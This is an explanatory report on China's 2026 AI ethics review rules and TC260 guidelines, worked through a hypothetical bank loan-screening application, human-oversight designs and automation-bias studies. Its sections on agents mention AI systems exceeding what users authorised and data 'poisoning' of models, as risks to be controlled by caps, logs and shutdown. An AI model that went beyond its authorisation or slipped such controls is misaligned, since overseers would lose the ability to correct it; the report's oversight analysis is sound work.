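The insulin software almost certainly belongs to the last group. After the committee's initial approval, the company would apply to the provincial authorities, or to the relevant ministry if it were a centrally owned enterprise. The authorities or ministry would convene at least five experts, none of whom could have sat on the committee that reviewed the project. The experts would judge whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and the committee would then make the final decision based on their findings.

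| Stage | Ordinary work | Listed high-risk work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | 30 days | 30 days for the committee, then 30 for the experts |
| Follow-up review | At least every 12 months | At least every 6 months |
| Emergency review | 72 hours | 36 hours for the committee's part |

These limits normally apply, but they are not absolute. Follow-up matters because a system can change after approval, and the committee can suspend or end a project whose risks have grown. The emergency procedure is for events such as an epidemic, when a hospital might need a new diagnostic tool within days. The 2023 rules count the experts' time towards the 72 hours, so the experts too would have about a day and a half. Those rules also forbid using an emergency to justify a lower standard of review.

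#### The exemption for services under filing rules

Under Article 26, a project can skip expert re-examination if regulators already control it through registration, filing or approval under the rules on deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and if ethics is part of that control. The industry ministry's science department, in its explanation of the Measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents the exemption as a way to lighten the burden on companies. The exemption does not cover the committee's own review.

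It could still remove much of what the list covers. A chatbot that can influence public opinion is on the list, but its provider must also file it. If officials accept the filing as proof of ethical compliance, outside ethics experts may never see the chatbot. The insulin software would not be exempt in this way, because it influences no public debate and generates no content. Geopolitechs also reports that companies must now submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but no article of the Measures contains that requirement.

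#### Penalties and first steps

The Measures set no fines of their own. Article 32 has authorities punish violations under the existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, so the size of a penalty depends on which of these a project has also broken. The 2023 rules name several violations, including starting work without approval and forging documents for a review, but they make the organisation itself primarily responsible for investigating them. If the organisation or the people who run it come under suspicion, a higher authority investigates.

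AI ethics review is at an early stage in practice. In May 2026, the industry ministry began piloting it in the provinces that host national pilot zones for AI innovation (Xinhua, *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services*, 2026).

### Enforcement in 2026

In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, according to Legal 500. The four-month provincial campaign that Li describes was probably the local part of it. Inspectors looked for missing labels, weak security review, poor control of training data and services that had skipped compulsory filing. The campaign also targeted illegal content, harm to children and AI "poisoning", which means feeding a model bad data so that it gives bad answers. In June, the agency opened a public platform for complaints about AI.

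These targets come almost entirely from rules that were binding before TC260 published its guidelines. A company preparing for an inspection would have done better to check its filings and labels than to study the nine principles. The guidelines still overlap considerably with the binding rules, so a firm that followed TC260's advice on labelling and protecting children would have been at less risk.

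### The Supreme People's Court and the question of fault

Courts may give the TC260 guidelines more weight than inspectors do. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on disputes over the misuse of AI. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute for AI and law at Tsinghua University, explained the court's guidelines in China Daily's interview *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026). By his account, building a digital avatar from a person's name, face or voice requires that person's authorisation. A judge can order a company to stop a current or imminent infringement before a lawsuit ends, but the order must go no further than necessary. If a car with driver-assistance features crashes, the driver, the manufacturer and the seller share liability.

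Shen also said that liability for infringement depends on fault, which he welcomed because it protects companies from indiscriminate claims. It also means that someone who sues over a harmful AI system has to show what the company should have done differently, and a judge has to decide what reasonable care would have required.

Chinese courts have already applied a duty of care to AI platforms. In a copyright case about the Japanese superhero Ultraman, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that an AI platform can be liable if it profits from infringement and fails to take reasonable measures to review and manage content. A court in Changsha applied a similar duty to a platform that stored infringing AI-made video clips on its own servers.

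TC260's guidelines are an obvious guide to what counts as reasonable, particularly since Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped write them. Suppose the insulin company gave patients no quick way to stop the pump, and a patient was injured. The patient's lawyer could point out that TC260 had recommended emergency intervention and that leading companies had endorsed the advice. The company could reply that the guidelines are voluntary, but it would then have to explain why it had chosen to do less than they recommend. The judge would not have to accept the lawyer's argument.

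## What developers and service providers are asked to do

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 requests a day for small personal loans and wants an AI application to predict which applicants will repay. Its engineers build the application and its lending department runs it, so the bank is both developer and service provider. The steps this hypothetical bank would take come from TC260's texts.

| Step | Role | Where it appears | What the bank would record |
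| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether to build | Developer | Interpretation, as "extreme caution" | Purpose, alternatives, who approved |
| Avoid a single metric | Developer | Interpretation | Every measure and its minimum |
| Make privacy and fairness the default | Developer | Draft only | Default settings; results by group |
| Log design decisions | Developer | Draft; interpretation asks for traceability | Each choice, its reasons and the rejected options |
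| Prepare a recall | Developer | Draft only | Which version made each decision |
| Assess ethical impact | Service provider | Draft only | Who could suffer harm, and the remedy |
| Collect the least data needed | Service provider | Interpretation | Purpose and deletion date of each item |
| Let people refuse or stop AI use | Service provider | Draft and interpretation | Numbers opting out and their waiting times |
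| Prepare emergency intervention | Service provider | Draft, interpretation and final text | Triggers, staff on duty, drills |
| Protect children, older and disabled people | Both | Interpretation and final text | Complaints and abandoned requests by group |

Digital Policy Alert found the advice marked "Draft only" in the April draft, but neither the official interpretation nor the published accounts of the final text mention it. TC260 may still have kept it. The interpretation also sets three minimum requirements for everyone, which SESEC translates as maintaining human control, preventing data misuse and focusing on vulnerable groups.

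### Deciding whether to build

The interpretation asks developers for extreme caution without saying what they should be cautious about. The bank could first ask whether it needs the application at all. A loan officer who spends 12 minutes on each request handles 40 in an eight-hour day, so 10,000 requests a day would take 250 officers. An application would answer in seconds and treat identical requests alike, which tired officers may not. But a careless officer can harm at most 40 applicants a day, while an application that gets 1% of its decisions wrong would harm 100, possibly all for the same reason.

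The bank lets the application approve the clear cases and has an officer read every file the application would refuse. This is a middle course between automating everything and leaving every decision to officers with a simple scorecard. It costs more than full automation, but officers spend their time where a mistake is most likely to hurt an applicant. It gives less protection to people the application wrongly approves, who may end up with a debt they cannot repay.

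The typical failure at this stage is to buy or build first and justify the decision later. An auditor could spot this if the memo on alternatives is dated after the server contract.

### Why one measure of success is not enough

If the bank judged its engineers only by the share of approved loans that go unpaid, they could bring that share close to zero by approving only the 500 safest applicants each day. Thousands of people who would have repaid would then have to borrow elsewhere, perhaps from an illegal lender. Accuracy can also mislead. If 7,200 of the 10,000 applicants would repay, a program that approves everyone is right 72% of the time.

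With a single measure, engineers know what to improve, and managers can't pick whichever number looks best that month. The bank can keep most of this clarity by fixing several limits before training begins. For example, it could set a cap on defaults, a minimum share of reliable borrowers who get a loan, a maximum gap between groups and a maximum share of refusals that officers overturn. If the application misses one of these limits, the bank doesn't launch it, and it doesn't move the limit to fit the results.

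### Fairness by default, and how two measures disagree

Defaults matter because few people change them. If the application shares applicants' data with the bank's insurance arm unless they object, most applicants' data will be shared. Making privacy the default would keep most of that data from the insurance arm, at some cost to its business. Fairness by default is harder to picture because no applicant would choose to be treated unfairly. It could mean that the application compares its results across groups every day, and that a branch manager trying to meet a monthly target cannot turn the check off.

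The bank still has to decide what the check should measure. Suppose that 6,000 of a day's applicants live in cities and 4,000 in the countryside, and that 80% of the urban applicants and 60% of the rural ones would repay. In both groups, the AI application approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Urban | Rural |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Would repay | 4,800 | 2,400 |
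| Would repay and get a loan | 4,320 | 2,160 |
| Would default and get a loan | 240 | 320 |
| Total approved | 4,560 | 2,480 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 62% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 90% | 90% |

One reasonable measure of fairness compares approval rates. By this measure, the application disadvantages rural applicants, who are 14 percentage points less likely to get a loan. Another measure compares approval rates only among people who would repay, and these are the same for both groups. The results differ because the application approves 90% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not, and a smaller share of rural applicants would repay.

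The bank could raise the rural approval rate to 76% by approving 560 more rural applicants a day. But only 240 of the rural applicants it refuses would repay, so at least 320 of the new loans would go to people who would default. If the bank identified and approved all 240, every reliable rural borrower would get a loan while one in ten reliable urban borrowers would not, so the second measure would show unfairness to urban borrowers. The bank could satisfy both measures only by approving 55% of the rural applicants who would default, compared with 20% of the urban ones. That would be an odd kind of fairness, because hundreds of rural applicants a day would take on debts they cannot pay.

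A manager could even argue that the original application favours rural applicants, since about 13% of its rural loans go unpaid, compared with 5% of its urban ones.

The best argument for comparing approval rates is that repayment records can reflect earlier unfairness. If rural borrowers paid higher interest for years, some will have defaulted because of it. The argument for comparing reliable borrowers is that it does not reward the bank for making bad loans. But this measure is hard to calculate, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could estimate how many would have by approving a small random sample of borderline applicants it would otherwise refuse, at some cost in bad debts.

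In the interpretation, TC260 asks for the elimination of prejudice and discrimination but does not name a measure of fairness. The bank would probably do best to aim for equal treatment of reliable borrowers, but also publish the gap in approval rates and investigate if it widens. It should choose its measure before it sees the results, because otherwise it will be tempted to adopt one it already passes.

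### Logging decisions and preparing a recall

The draft asked for audit logs of design decisions, which differ from logs of what the application does. The application's log would gain 10,000 entries a day, each with an applicant's data, score and outcome, while the design log might gain only a few a month. In the design log, engineers could record that they left out applicants' postcodes because a postcode reveals whether someone lives in the countryside, and that the defaults ceiling rose slightly as a result. Two years later, a new engineer who wants to improve the predictions would find that entry before putting postcodes back.

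Where liability depends on fault, a bank without such logs would struggle to prove that it had acted carefully. Engineers may still dislike keeping them, because they take time and because an entry showing that the bank knew about a flaw and launched anyway would help an applicant who sued.

The bank's engineers can withdraw their software from every branch within minutes, whereas a carmaker recalling a car has to ask its owner to bring it to a garage. But the bank still has to deal with the decisions the software has already made. Suppose an update makes the application treat a blank "employer" field as unemployment. Three applicants in a hundred leave the field blank, and officers who trust the score confirm the refusals. If the bank notices after nine days, the error has affected about 2,700 people.

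The bank can find them only if it recorded which version of the application handled each request. Restoring the old version does not repair the harm already done, so the bank also has to either reassess all 2,700 or invite them to apply again. Reassessment is more work, but an invitation helps only the people who read it, and some of them will have already borrowed elsewhere on worse terms.

### Assessing the impact before launch

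The ethics committee for a development project reviews what the engineers intend to build. The draft asked service providers for a separate ethics impact assessment, which can cover the people who will use the service. For the bank, these include a farmer who is paid once a year, at harvest, and a widow whose late husband held all the family's accounts. An application designed around monthly salaries may rate both as unreliable.

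The Personal Information Protection Law already makes part of this work compulsory. A firm that uses personal data for automated decisions must assess the effect on people's rights beforehand and keep the report for at least three years. The bank could write one document for both purposes, which would save time and prevent contradictions. But privacy lawyers might then write all of it, and the farmer's problem isn't about privacy. An assessment has failed if nothing about the service changes because of it, or if the bank copied it from its last product.

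### How much data to collect

To decide on a loan, a bank needs the applicant's income, existing debts and repayment history, but not their contact list. Some lenders have wanted contact lists so they could pressure borrowers' friends. If thieves stole such a list, they would also have the details of people who had never applied for a loan.

Electricity bills and mobile payments are a harder case. They reveal a lot about a household, but without them the bank might turn down a reliable rural borrower who has never had a bank loan. The bank could train the application with and without each item, and keep only the items that clearly improve its decisions. It could also collect the bills only from applicants who have no credit history and who agree.

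### Letting people refuse or stop

The draft asked for clear ways to refuse or stop AI use, and the interpretation says service providers should "guarantee the right to opt out". That right goes further than Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law because, taken literally, it would also let an applicant choose a human officer from the start.

If 2% of applicants asked for a human decision, five officers could handle their 200 requests a day. The bank might worry that people with weak finances would opt out of the AI decision in the hope of a more lenient one. It can check by comparing defaults on the two routes. It could also offer human review only after a refusal. This is cheaper, but the officer will have seen the AI application's score and may be reluctant to contradict it.

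An opt-out can be useless if the alternative is too slow. If the application gives an answer in three minutes and a bank officer takes three weeks, a family that needs a new boiler in January has no real choice. The bank should therefore record waiting times as well as the number of people who opt out. It also has to decide what to do when someone stops halfway through. The simplest option is to delete the data already collected, except what the law requires the bank to keep.

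### Preparing for an emergency

Emergency intervention has the strongest support of all the steps. Jiang and Shi report that the final text calls for mechanisms for human control, emergency response and intervention at key stages. An emergency intervention stops the harm until somebody can correct the product, for example through a recall.

The bank first has to decide what counts as an emergency. It could sound an alarm when the rural approval rate moves more than five percentage points from its usual 62%. But if requests arrive evenly around the clock, only about 170 rural applicants apply each hour, and chance alone would move the hourly rate that far about four times a day. Staff would soon ignore the alarm. Chance would almost never move the rate five points over a whole day, but by then the application has handled 10,000 requests. The bank might therefore check the rate both hourly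 and daily, and allow a larger change in the hourly rate before sounding the alarm.

The bank also needs a plan for what happens after someone stops the application. About 80 officers are enough to review the application's refusals and handle people who opt out, but working by hand they can decide only 3,200 requests a day. The other 6,800 would have to wait unless the bank went back to an earlier version of the software. Approving everyone until the repair is finished would be quick but very expensive. The worst failure would be to discover at night that the only person allowed to stop the application is an engineer on holiday, which a drill would reveal in advance.

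### Children, older and disabled people

SESEC's summary lists minors, the elderly and people with disabilities as the vulnerable groups that the guidelines protect. A child should not get a loan at all, so a bank's main task with minors is to check applicants' ages. It has to do so without keeping more of a child's data than it needs to refuse the loan.

Older customers are more often at risk of being excluded by the application or of having someone else use it in their name. A son who knows his mother's password could borrow RMB 50,000 on her phone in a few minutes. Calling customers before paying out would let the bank stop some of these loans, but it would also delay and perhaps offend customers who had managed well alone. The bank could call only about unusual requests, such as a first loan paid into a new account, whatever the customer's age.

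Disabled applicants may not get as far as a decision. If the application asks people to blink at a camera to prove who they are, a man with facial paralysis can't apply, and he won't appear in any table of approval rates. So the bank should also count the requests that people begin but don't finish. Offering everyone another way to prove their identity is safer than asking applicants whether they have a disability, because some would fear the effect on their score.

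Binding rules already require something similar of recommendation services. According to the law firm Han Kun, providers must offer a mode for minors that limits types of content and time spent, and services suited to older people. Legal 500 also lists consumers and platform workers among the groups those rules protect. A loan-screening program is not obviously a recommendation service, so for such programs the guidelines may go further than the law.

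### The five key scenarios

TC260's interpretation lists five key scenarios: life and health, social governance, information and news, knowledge production, and financial activities. It does not explain why it chose them, though in most of them a mistake is hard to reverse or spreads quickly to other people. It also does not say what extra care they need. Li mentions only human oversight, but other Chinese documents from 2026 give some detail.

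**Finance.** On 18 June, China's financial regulator issued 32-point guidance on AI in banking and insurance, Xinhua reported. Among other things, it asks firms to grade their AI uses by risk, control which high-risk uses they adopt, and set up human supervision and intervention at the key points of those uses. Loan screening would presumably count as high-risk, since it decides who can borrow. The invented bank would therefore get much the same advice from its own regulator.

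**Life and health.** In June, TC260 asked for comments on a draft security guide for AI in healthcare. According to LexisNexis (2026), the draft keeps physicians as the decision-makers and allows AI only as an auxiliary tool. On 27 August, the science ministry published ethics guidance for research on AI in medical imaging, written by the medical subcommittee of the national science ethics committee. Science and Technology Daily (2026) reports that the guidance asks researchers to test an algorithm on different devices, in different hospitals and with different populations. An algorithm trained to find tumours on one hospital's new scanner may miss them on an older machine elsewhere.

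Under the same guidance, patients must have a way to withdraw permission to use their data, and researchers should check for bias during data collection, labelling, training and evaluation. Researchers should also be cautious about training on synthetic data. This guidance is far more specific than TC260's principles, and much of it would suit the bank. The bank should confirm that an application trained on borrowers in Shanghai works in Gansu before relying on it there.

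**Social governance** covers the state's dealings with the public, such as allocating benefits or school places. A mother whose child loses a school place can't turn to another education bureau, as an applicant refused by one bank can try another. That is a strong reason for an office to offer an explanation and an appeal without waiting for a complaint.

**Information and news.** Jiang and Shi report that the guidelines call for stronger risk governance of AI-generated and recommended content. The stated dangers include "cognitive misleading". A news service could reduce this danger by having an editor confirm an AI-written flood warning before sending it to a million phones. This would delay the warning for some people who may need to leave their homes at once, but having an editor on duty through the night would shorten the delay.

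TC260's interpretation doesn't define **knowledge production**, but the term probably includes research, teaching and reference works. If a chatbot invents a court case and a textbook prints it, students will repeat it, and later chatbots may be trained on what those students write. A publisher could require its writers to open every source that an AI system cites. TC260 released a draft guide for education alongside the one for healthcare, so more detailed advice for schools may follow.

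### Jobs and the missing clause

It is unclear whether the final text includes the draft's clause against building AI mainly to replace workers. SESEC, Li, Jiang and Shi, and the Shanghai government's Shanghai Weekly Bulletin (2026) all describe the final text without mentioning the clause. CoinGeek's *China, Singapore seek to maintain human leadership amid AI boom* (2026) suggests that the guidelines would help avoid job replacement, but it relies on China Daily, where the remark about job displacement comes from Fan Kefeng's comments, not the guidelines.

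Mok's translation highlights a line about avoiding blind reliance on AI and retaining human judgment. Neither that line nor the warning against excessive replacement of human decision-making protects employment itself. The bank respects human judgment by having an officer read every refusal, but it needs only about 80 of its 250 officers, and the other 170 have lost their old work.

#### What Chinese tribunals have decided

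Chinese labour law gives these officers more protection than the guidelines do. An employer can end a contract with 30 days' notice, or a month's pay instead, if a major change in objective circumstances has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on a new one. Some companies have argued that AI is such a change.

Beijing's human resources bureau published an account of one of these disputes in December 2025. A technology company had employed Liu to collect map data by hand. It then switched to automated collection with AI, abolished Liu's department and ended Liu's contract. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not an unforeseeable event.

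A second case, from the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, became public in April 2026. A company wanted to use AI to do the work of an employee named Zhou, who checked the quality of AI output. It offered Zhou another post at much lower pay and dismissed Zhou for refusing. The court held that this dismissal was also unlawful and that the lower-paid post was not a reasonable offer.

Neither tribunal told a company to stop using AI, so the rulings are narrower than CoinGeek suggests when it treats such decisions as a sign of China's commitment to its human workforce. The Labour Contract Law allows mass redundancies for major technological innovation if the employer has first tried to change the contracts, listened to the union or the staff, and reported its plan to the labour authorities.

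For the bank, the difference between a lawful redundancy and an unlawful dismissal is mainly cost. An officer with ten years' service who earns RMB 12,500 a month would get about RMB 125,000 in ordinary severance pay. If the dismissal were unlawful, the officer could claim double that or demand the job back. For 170 such officers, the bank would pay about RMB 21 million for lawful redundancies or RMB 42 million for unlawful ones. It would save about RMB 25 million a year in salaries, so it would recover even the higher amount within two years. Compensation therefore slows such dismissals but would not stop a determined employer.

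#### Whether such a clause is a good idea

The best argument for the draft's clause is that it applies earlier than labour law. A tribunal can help Liu or Zhou, but not a graduate whom the bank would otherwise have hired. A developer who has to consider employment when designing a tool might build one that helps officers with difficult files instead of one that replaces them.

But developers rarely decide who keeps a job. One bank might use the application to serve three times as many customers with the same staff, while another might use identical software to close its lending department. Some jobs are also worth replacing on purpose. Few people would object to a robot built solely to replace the workers who inspect mines for gas. The clause also fits poorly with the priorities in TC260's later AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which calls promoting AI innovation and development the first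 task, though it gives development and safety equal weight.

The clause would apply to the bank only if the proposal to its board listed the RMB 25 million saved in salaries as the only benefit. TC260 could ask for something easier to check, such as an estimate of how many jobs an application will affect and a plan to retrain or reassign those workers. The bank would then have to plan for its 170 officers before launch, whatever its motive.

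## How to keep a human in control of an AI application, and how it fails

Jiang and Shi report that the guidelines call for ensuring that "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans". But TC260's interpretation, in SESEC's translation, doesn't define judgment, supervision, intervention or correction, the four powers that people are supposed to keep. Each needs something different in a working product, and a firm that provides one can easily believe it has provided all four. For example, the bank with the loan-screening application may think its officers are in control because they can overrule any score. But if nobody compares results across branches, the bank won't notice that one branch's scanner is misreading payslips.

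### What each of the four powers needs

Judgment means that a person forms their own view of the case. To do that, a loan officer needs the applicant's file as well as the AI's score, time to read the file, enough experience to notice what is odd, and a manager who tolerates disagreement. If the bank rates officers by the number of files they close, they can get a good rating fastest by agreeing with the AI. Officers also need to know roughly why the AI reached its result. In its January draft of a general safety guide, TC260 recommends testing systems that make major decisions for explainability and transparency, and checking that their decisions remain reliable when the input is disturbed.

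Supervising an AI application means knowing how it behaves over many cases. This takes logs, results broken down by group and branch, and someone whose job is to review them. An error that affects one loan applicant in a hundred looks like an ordinary refusal to each officer who sees it. In its January draft, TC260 asks for monitoring staff in proportion to the scale of the service, but only for services that can spread public opinion, so a lender has to work out for itself how many it needs.

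Intervention is the ability to stop the application or take over from it in time. The January draft is most concrete about this. Under the draft, firms should plan for one-click takeover, rollback to an earlier version and emergency shutdown before they build anything, and should ideally have a backup product ready for serious incidents. A system that shares physical space with people should have a manual stop that is easy to use. Having time to intervene matters as much as having the controls. If the bank waits an hour after approval before paying out, its staff can use that hour to stop a mistaken loan, which they couldn't do if it paid out instantly.

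Correction covers both the individual decision and its cause. The bank has to be able to reopen a file, tell the applicant and change the outcome, and it has to tell its engineers about the mistake. Otherwise, officers may keep correcting the same error because the application still makes it.

### Three ways to divide the work

A firm can have a person approve every decision or only those the system flags, or it can let the system act while a person monitors it and can stop it. Greater capability alone does not justify giving a system more freedom. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design choice, separate from its capability.

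Approving every decision suits cases that are few, serious and hard to reverse, provided the person knows something the system doesn't. For example, a surgeon who has examined the patient can usefully check an AI-drawn plan for an operation. Flagging suits large volumes of mostly routine cases, if the system can recognise the difficult ones in advance. Monitoring suits work that is too fast for approval, or where each mistake is small and easy to undo. A system that blocks suspicious card payments has to act within a second or so, and a customer whose card it blocks by mistake can phone the bank.

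The loan application shows how much staff time each choice takes. All the figures here are invented. An officer takes 12 minutes to make a full decision but might take six to check an existing recommendation. Suppose that 200 of the application's 10,000 daily decisions are wrong, meaning that a careful officer with the whole file would change them. (A sound loan that later goes unpaid doesn't count as wrong.) Reviewing every decision takes 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working eight hours each without a break. If people review only the 5% of decisions that the application flags, they have 500 files and 50 hours of work, so the bank needs seven reviewers.

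Suppose also that the flags catch 60% of the wrong decisions and that reviewers correct 70% of the wrong decisions they see. The flagged files then contain 120 wrong decisions, and reviewers correct 84 of them. The 116 that remain include 36 that reviewers saw but didn't correct and 80 that were never flagged.

| Arrangement | Staff | Errors corrected | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person approves every decision | 125 | 140 | 60 |
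| A person approves flagged decisions | 7 | 84 | 116 |
| A person monitors and can stop the system | 3, one per shift | 0 | 200 |

Each of the seven reviewers corrects 12 errors a day. The 118 extra people needed to review everything would correct only 56 more a day, about one each every two days. Training the seven reviewers better also has a limit, because even perfect reviewers could not correct the 80 errors that nobody flagged.

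The table probably overstates how well full review works, because it assumes that reviewers stay equally alert whatever they read. Nearly one file in four is wrong in the flagged pile, compared with one in 50 in the full pile, and people are worse at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewing loan files is a different task, but if rarity had the same effect at the bank and full reviewers corrected less than 42% of the errors, they would correct fewer than the seven people reviewing the flagged files.

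Reviewers also make new mistakes. If they wrongly overturn 1% of the correct decisions they see, full review adds 98 errors a day and flagged review adds about four. The daily total becomes 158 errors with full review and 120 with flagged review, so the bank would be paying 118 more people under full review and getting more errors.

An application usually flags a case because its score is close to the limit, so it won't flag a wrong decision when the score is far from the limit. The bank can add flags that don't depend on the score, such as flags for missing data, contradictory documents or unusually large loans. It can also have reviewers read 200 randomly chosen unflagged files a day, which takes 20 hours of work. The sample would contain only one or two errors a day, but over a month the bank would learn roughly how many errors were going unflagged.

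Under its existing plan, officers decide every refused file afresh, so refusal is in effect the flag for review. This takes about 74 people at 12 minutes a file, and it cannot catch wrongful approvals.

Monitoring corrects none of the 200 scattered errors, because the person watching sees totals, not individual files. It helps when a fault appears suddenly. If an update makes the application misjudge one request in 20, and it handles about 417 an hour, it will make about 21 more wrong decisions every hour. If someone stops the application after four hours, the fault affects about 83 people, compared with 500 after a full day. The bank therefore needs monitoring in addition to either form of review.

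### Which decisions an AI agent may take alone

On 8 May 2026, 11 days before TC260 published its guidelines, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planning agency) and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). The policy lacks the force of law (Hogan Lovells, *The month in 5 bytes*, 2026), but it is more exact than the guidelines about what people should control.

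Its sixth clause, in the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, separates three kinds of decision:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make if the user authorises them
- decisions that the agent may make by itself

Users have the right to know about the decisions an agent makes by itself, and they keep the final say over them. The agent must never go beyond what the user has authorised.

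The agencies want clear boundaries between what an AI may do alone, what it may do with permission and what it must leave to a person, but they don't draw them. A travel agent program could reasonably compare fares by itself, book a refundable room with permission and leave the choice of destination to the traveller. Payments, file deletions and messages to customers are harder to classify. If an agent has already sent a hotel a non-refundable deposit, the traveller's final say means little because they can't get the money back. The sensible test is therefore whether a person can still undo the action when they learn of it. Singapore's framework for agents, published on 20 May, similarly singles out high-stakes and irreversible decisions.

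If a cautious designer made the agent ask about everything, the traveller, like the bank's full reviewers, would face a long series of requests that are nearly all harmless. After the fortieth, most people would tap "yes" without reading.

Limits that work without anyone's attention can help. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think people who fear runaway agents assume the agents will have unlimited resources and permissions, when people can limit their computing power, credit and access, and shut them down. Whether or not that answers the worst fears, such limits are useful to a bank. If its lending agent can pay out no more than RMB 5 million a night, a fault at 2 a.m. can cost no more than that, even if the person on duty is asleep. The limit has to be set in a payment system that the agent can't change.

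The policy also calls for built-in rules and "behavioural guardrails", tools that detect, block and recover from an agent's violations, and joint review by people and machines. It suggests using blockchain, a record that is hard to alter, to trace what agents do in important settings. Such a record would help people correct an agent's mistakes, but it could not stop a bad payment.

The three kinds of decision fit a personal assistant better than a bank's agent, because it is unclear who the agent's user is. If the user is the loan officer, the final say belongs to the bank, and the clause does nothing for the applicant. If the user is the applicant, the clause cannot mean what it seems to, since applicants cannot have the final say over whether a bank lends them money. Applicants would still depend on their right under the Personal Information Protection Law to refuse a decision made by automation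 alone.

In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses of agents to permit and may require filing, testing and recalls. For entertainment and office work, they will rely mostly on self-assessment, the platforms' own rules and industry self-regulation. The government is also promoting agents in the sensitive sectors. One clause encourages financial agents that identify risks in credit approval. An official explained the policy by citing a national target of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. A bank under pressure to meet such a target may be tempted to leave the second kind of decision to the agent as well.

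### Physicians as decision-makers

TC260's draft guide for AI in healthcare, released in June 2026, is stricter. According to the summary in Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), physicians must review and confirm an AI system's output, including diagnoses and treatment plans. They should consider the patient's medical history and lifestyle, and not rely blindly on the system. Hospitals should tell patients how far AI is involved in their care, and patients may refuse it.

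Requiring a person to approve every decision takes more staff. In a hospital that takes 1,200 chest X-rays a day, with each needing four minutes of a radiologist's time, reading them all takes ten radiologists. If an AI system could clear the 70% that are plainly normal, three radiologists could read the rest. The draft appears to rule out that saving, which matters most in a county hospital that can't find ten radiologists. But human approval also gives every patient a doctor's opinion and prevents a flaw in the system from clearing hundreds of people with lung disease unnoticed.

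Comments on this draft and its companion for education were due by 24 June. TC260 intends its sector guides to add to the general guide, whose January draft states that final control over AI belongs to humans. A school that used AI to mark essays would therefore also need a way for teachers to take over and a record of who chose the system.

The healthcare draft depends on physicians noticing when the system is wrong, but a physician who clicks "confirm" after two seconds still meets its literal requirements.

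### How well people catch an AI system's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. Qazi and colleagues (2025) measured it in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors six written cases with diagnostic advice from a version of ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 21). All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so training of that length did not solve the problem. The gap was probably larger on the flawed cases, because the average also includes three cases with sound advice.

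Experienced reviewers are somewhat less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A hospital that has its most junior staff confirm AI suggestions, because the work looks routine, is giving the task to the people least likely to notice errors.

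Explainability is a weak safeguard if the explanation is as hard to judge as the diagnosis. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 American clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when they used a deliberately biased model, and by 9 points when they also saw images highlighting what the model had relied on. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

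These three experiments planted errors at a high rate to see how people would react, so they can't measure how much harm a mostly accurate system does. Doctors often do better with AI than without it. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to work through five cases with or without the model. Those who had it scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. But they scored about the same as the model by itself, so there was little sign that their judgment improved on its answers.

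A popular remedy is to make people commit to an opinion before they see the AI system's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) tested this with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the system's opinion first reached 85% accuracy, and those who gave their own first reached 82%, which was not a significant difference. A control group with ordinary reference tools reached 75%. The order may matter more when the system is wrong, but the trial gives a bank no strong reason to spend extra minutes getting people's opinions first.

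Older research suggests that a human reviewer is worth having when people are better at the task than the AI system. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (a small effect). The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Where people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination tended to beat both. The systems in those experiments are now old, and AI has since overtaken people on many more tasks, so cases where adding a person gives worse results than the AI alone are now more common.

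For the bank, this suggests sending officers the files on which they can get information that the application can't, for example by phoning a farmer to ask when the harvest money arrives. An officer who only rereads the numbers the application has already used will mostly either accept its answer or make it worse.

Deference to algorithms is not inevitable. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments with 2,854 participants, 1,345 of them civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. A reviewer may therefore trust advice in general too readily, in which case replacing the application with a senior colleague would not help.

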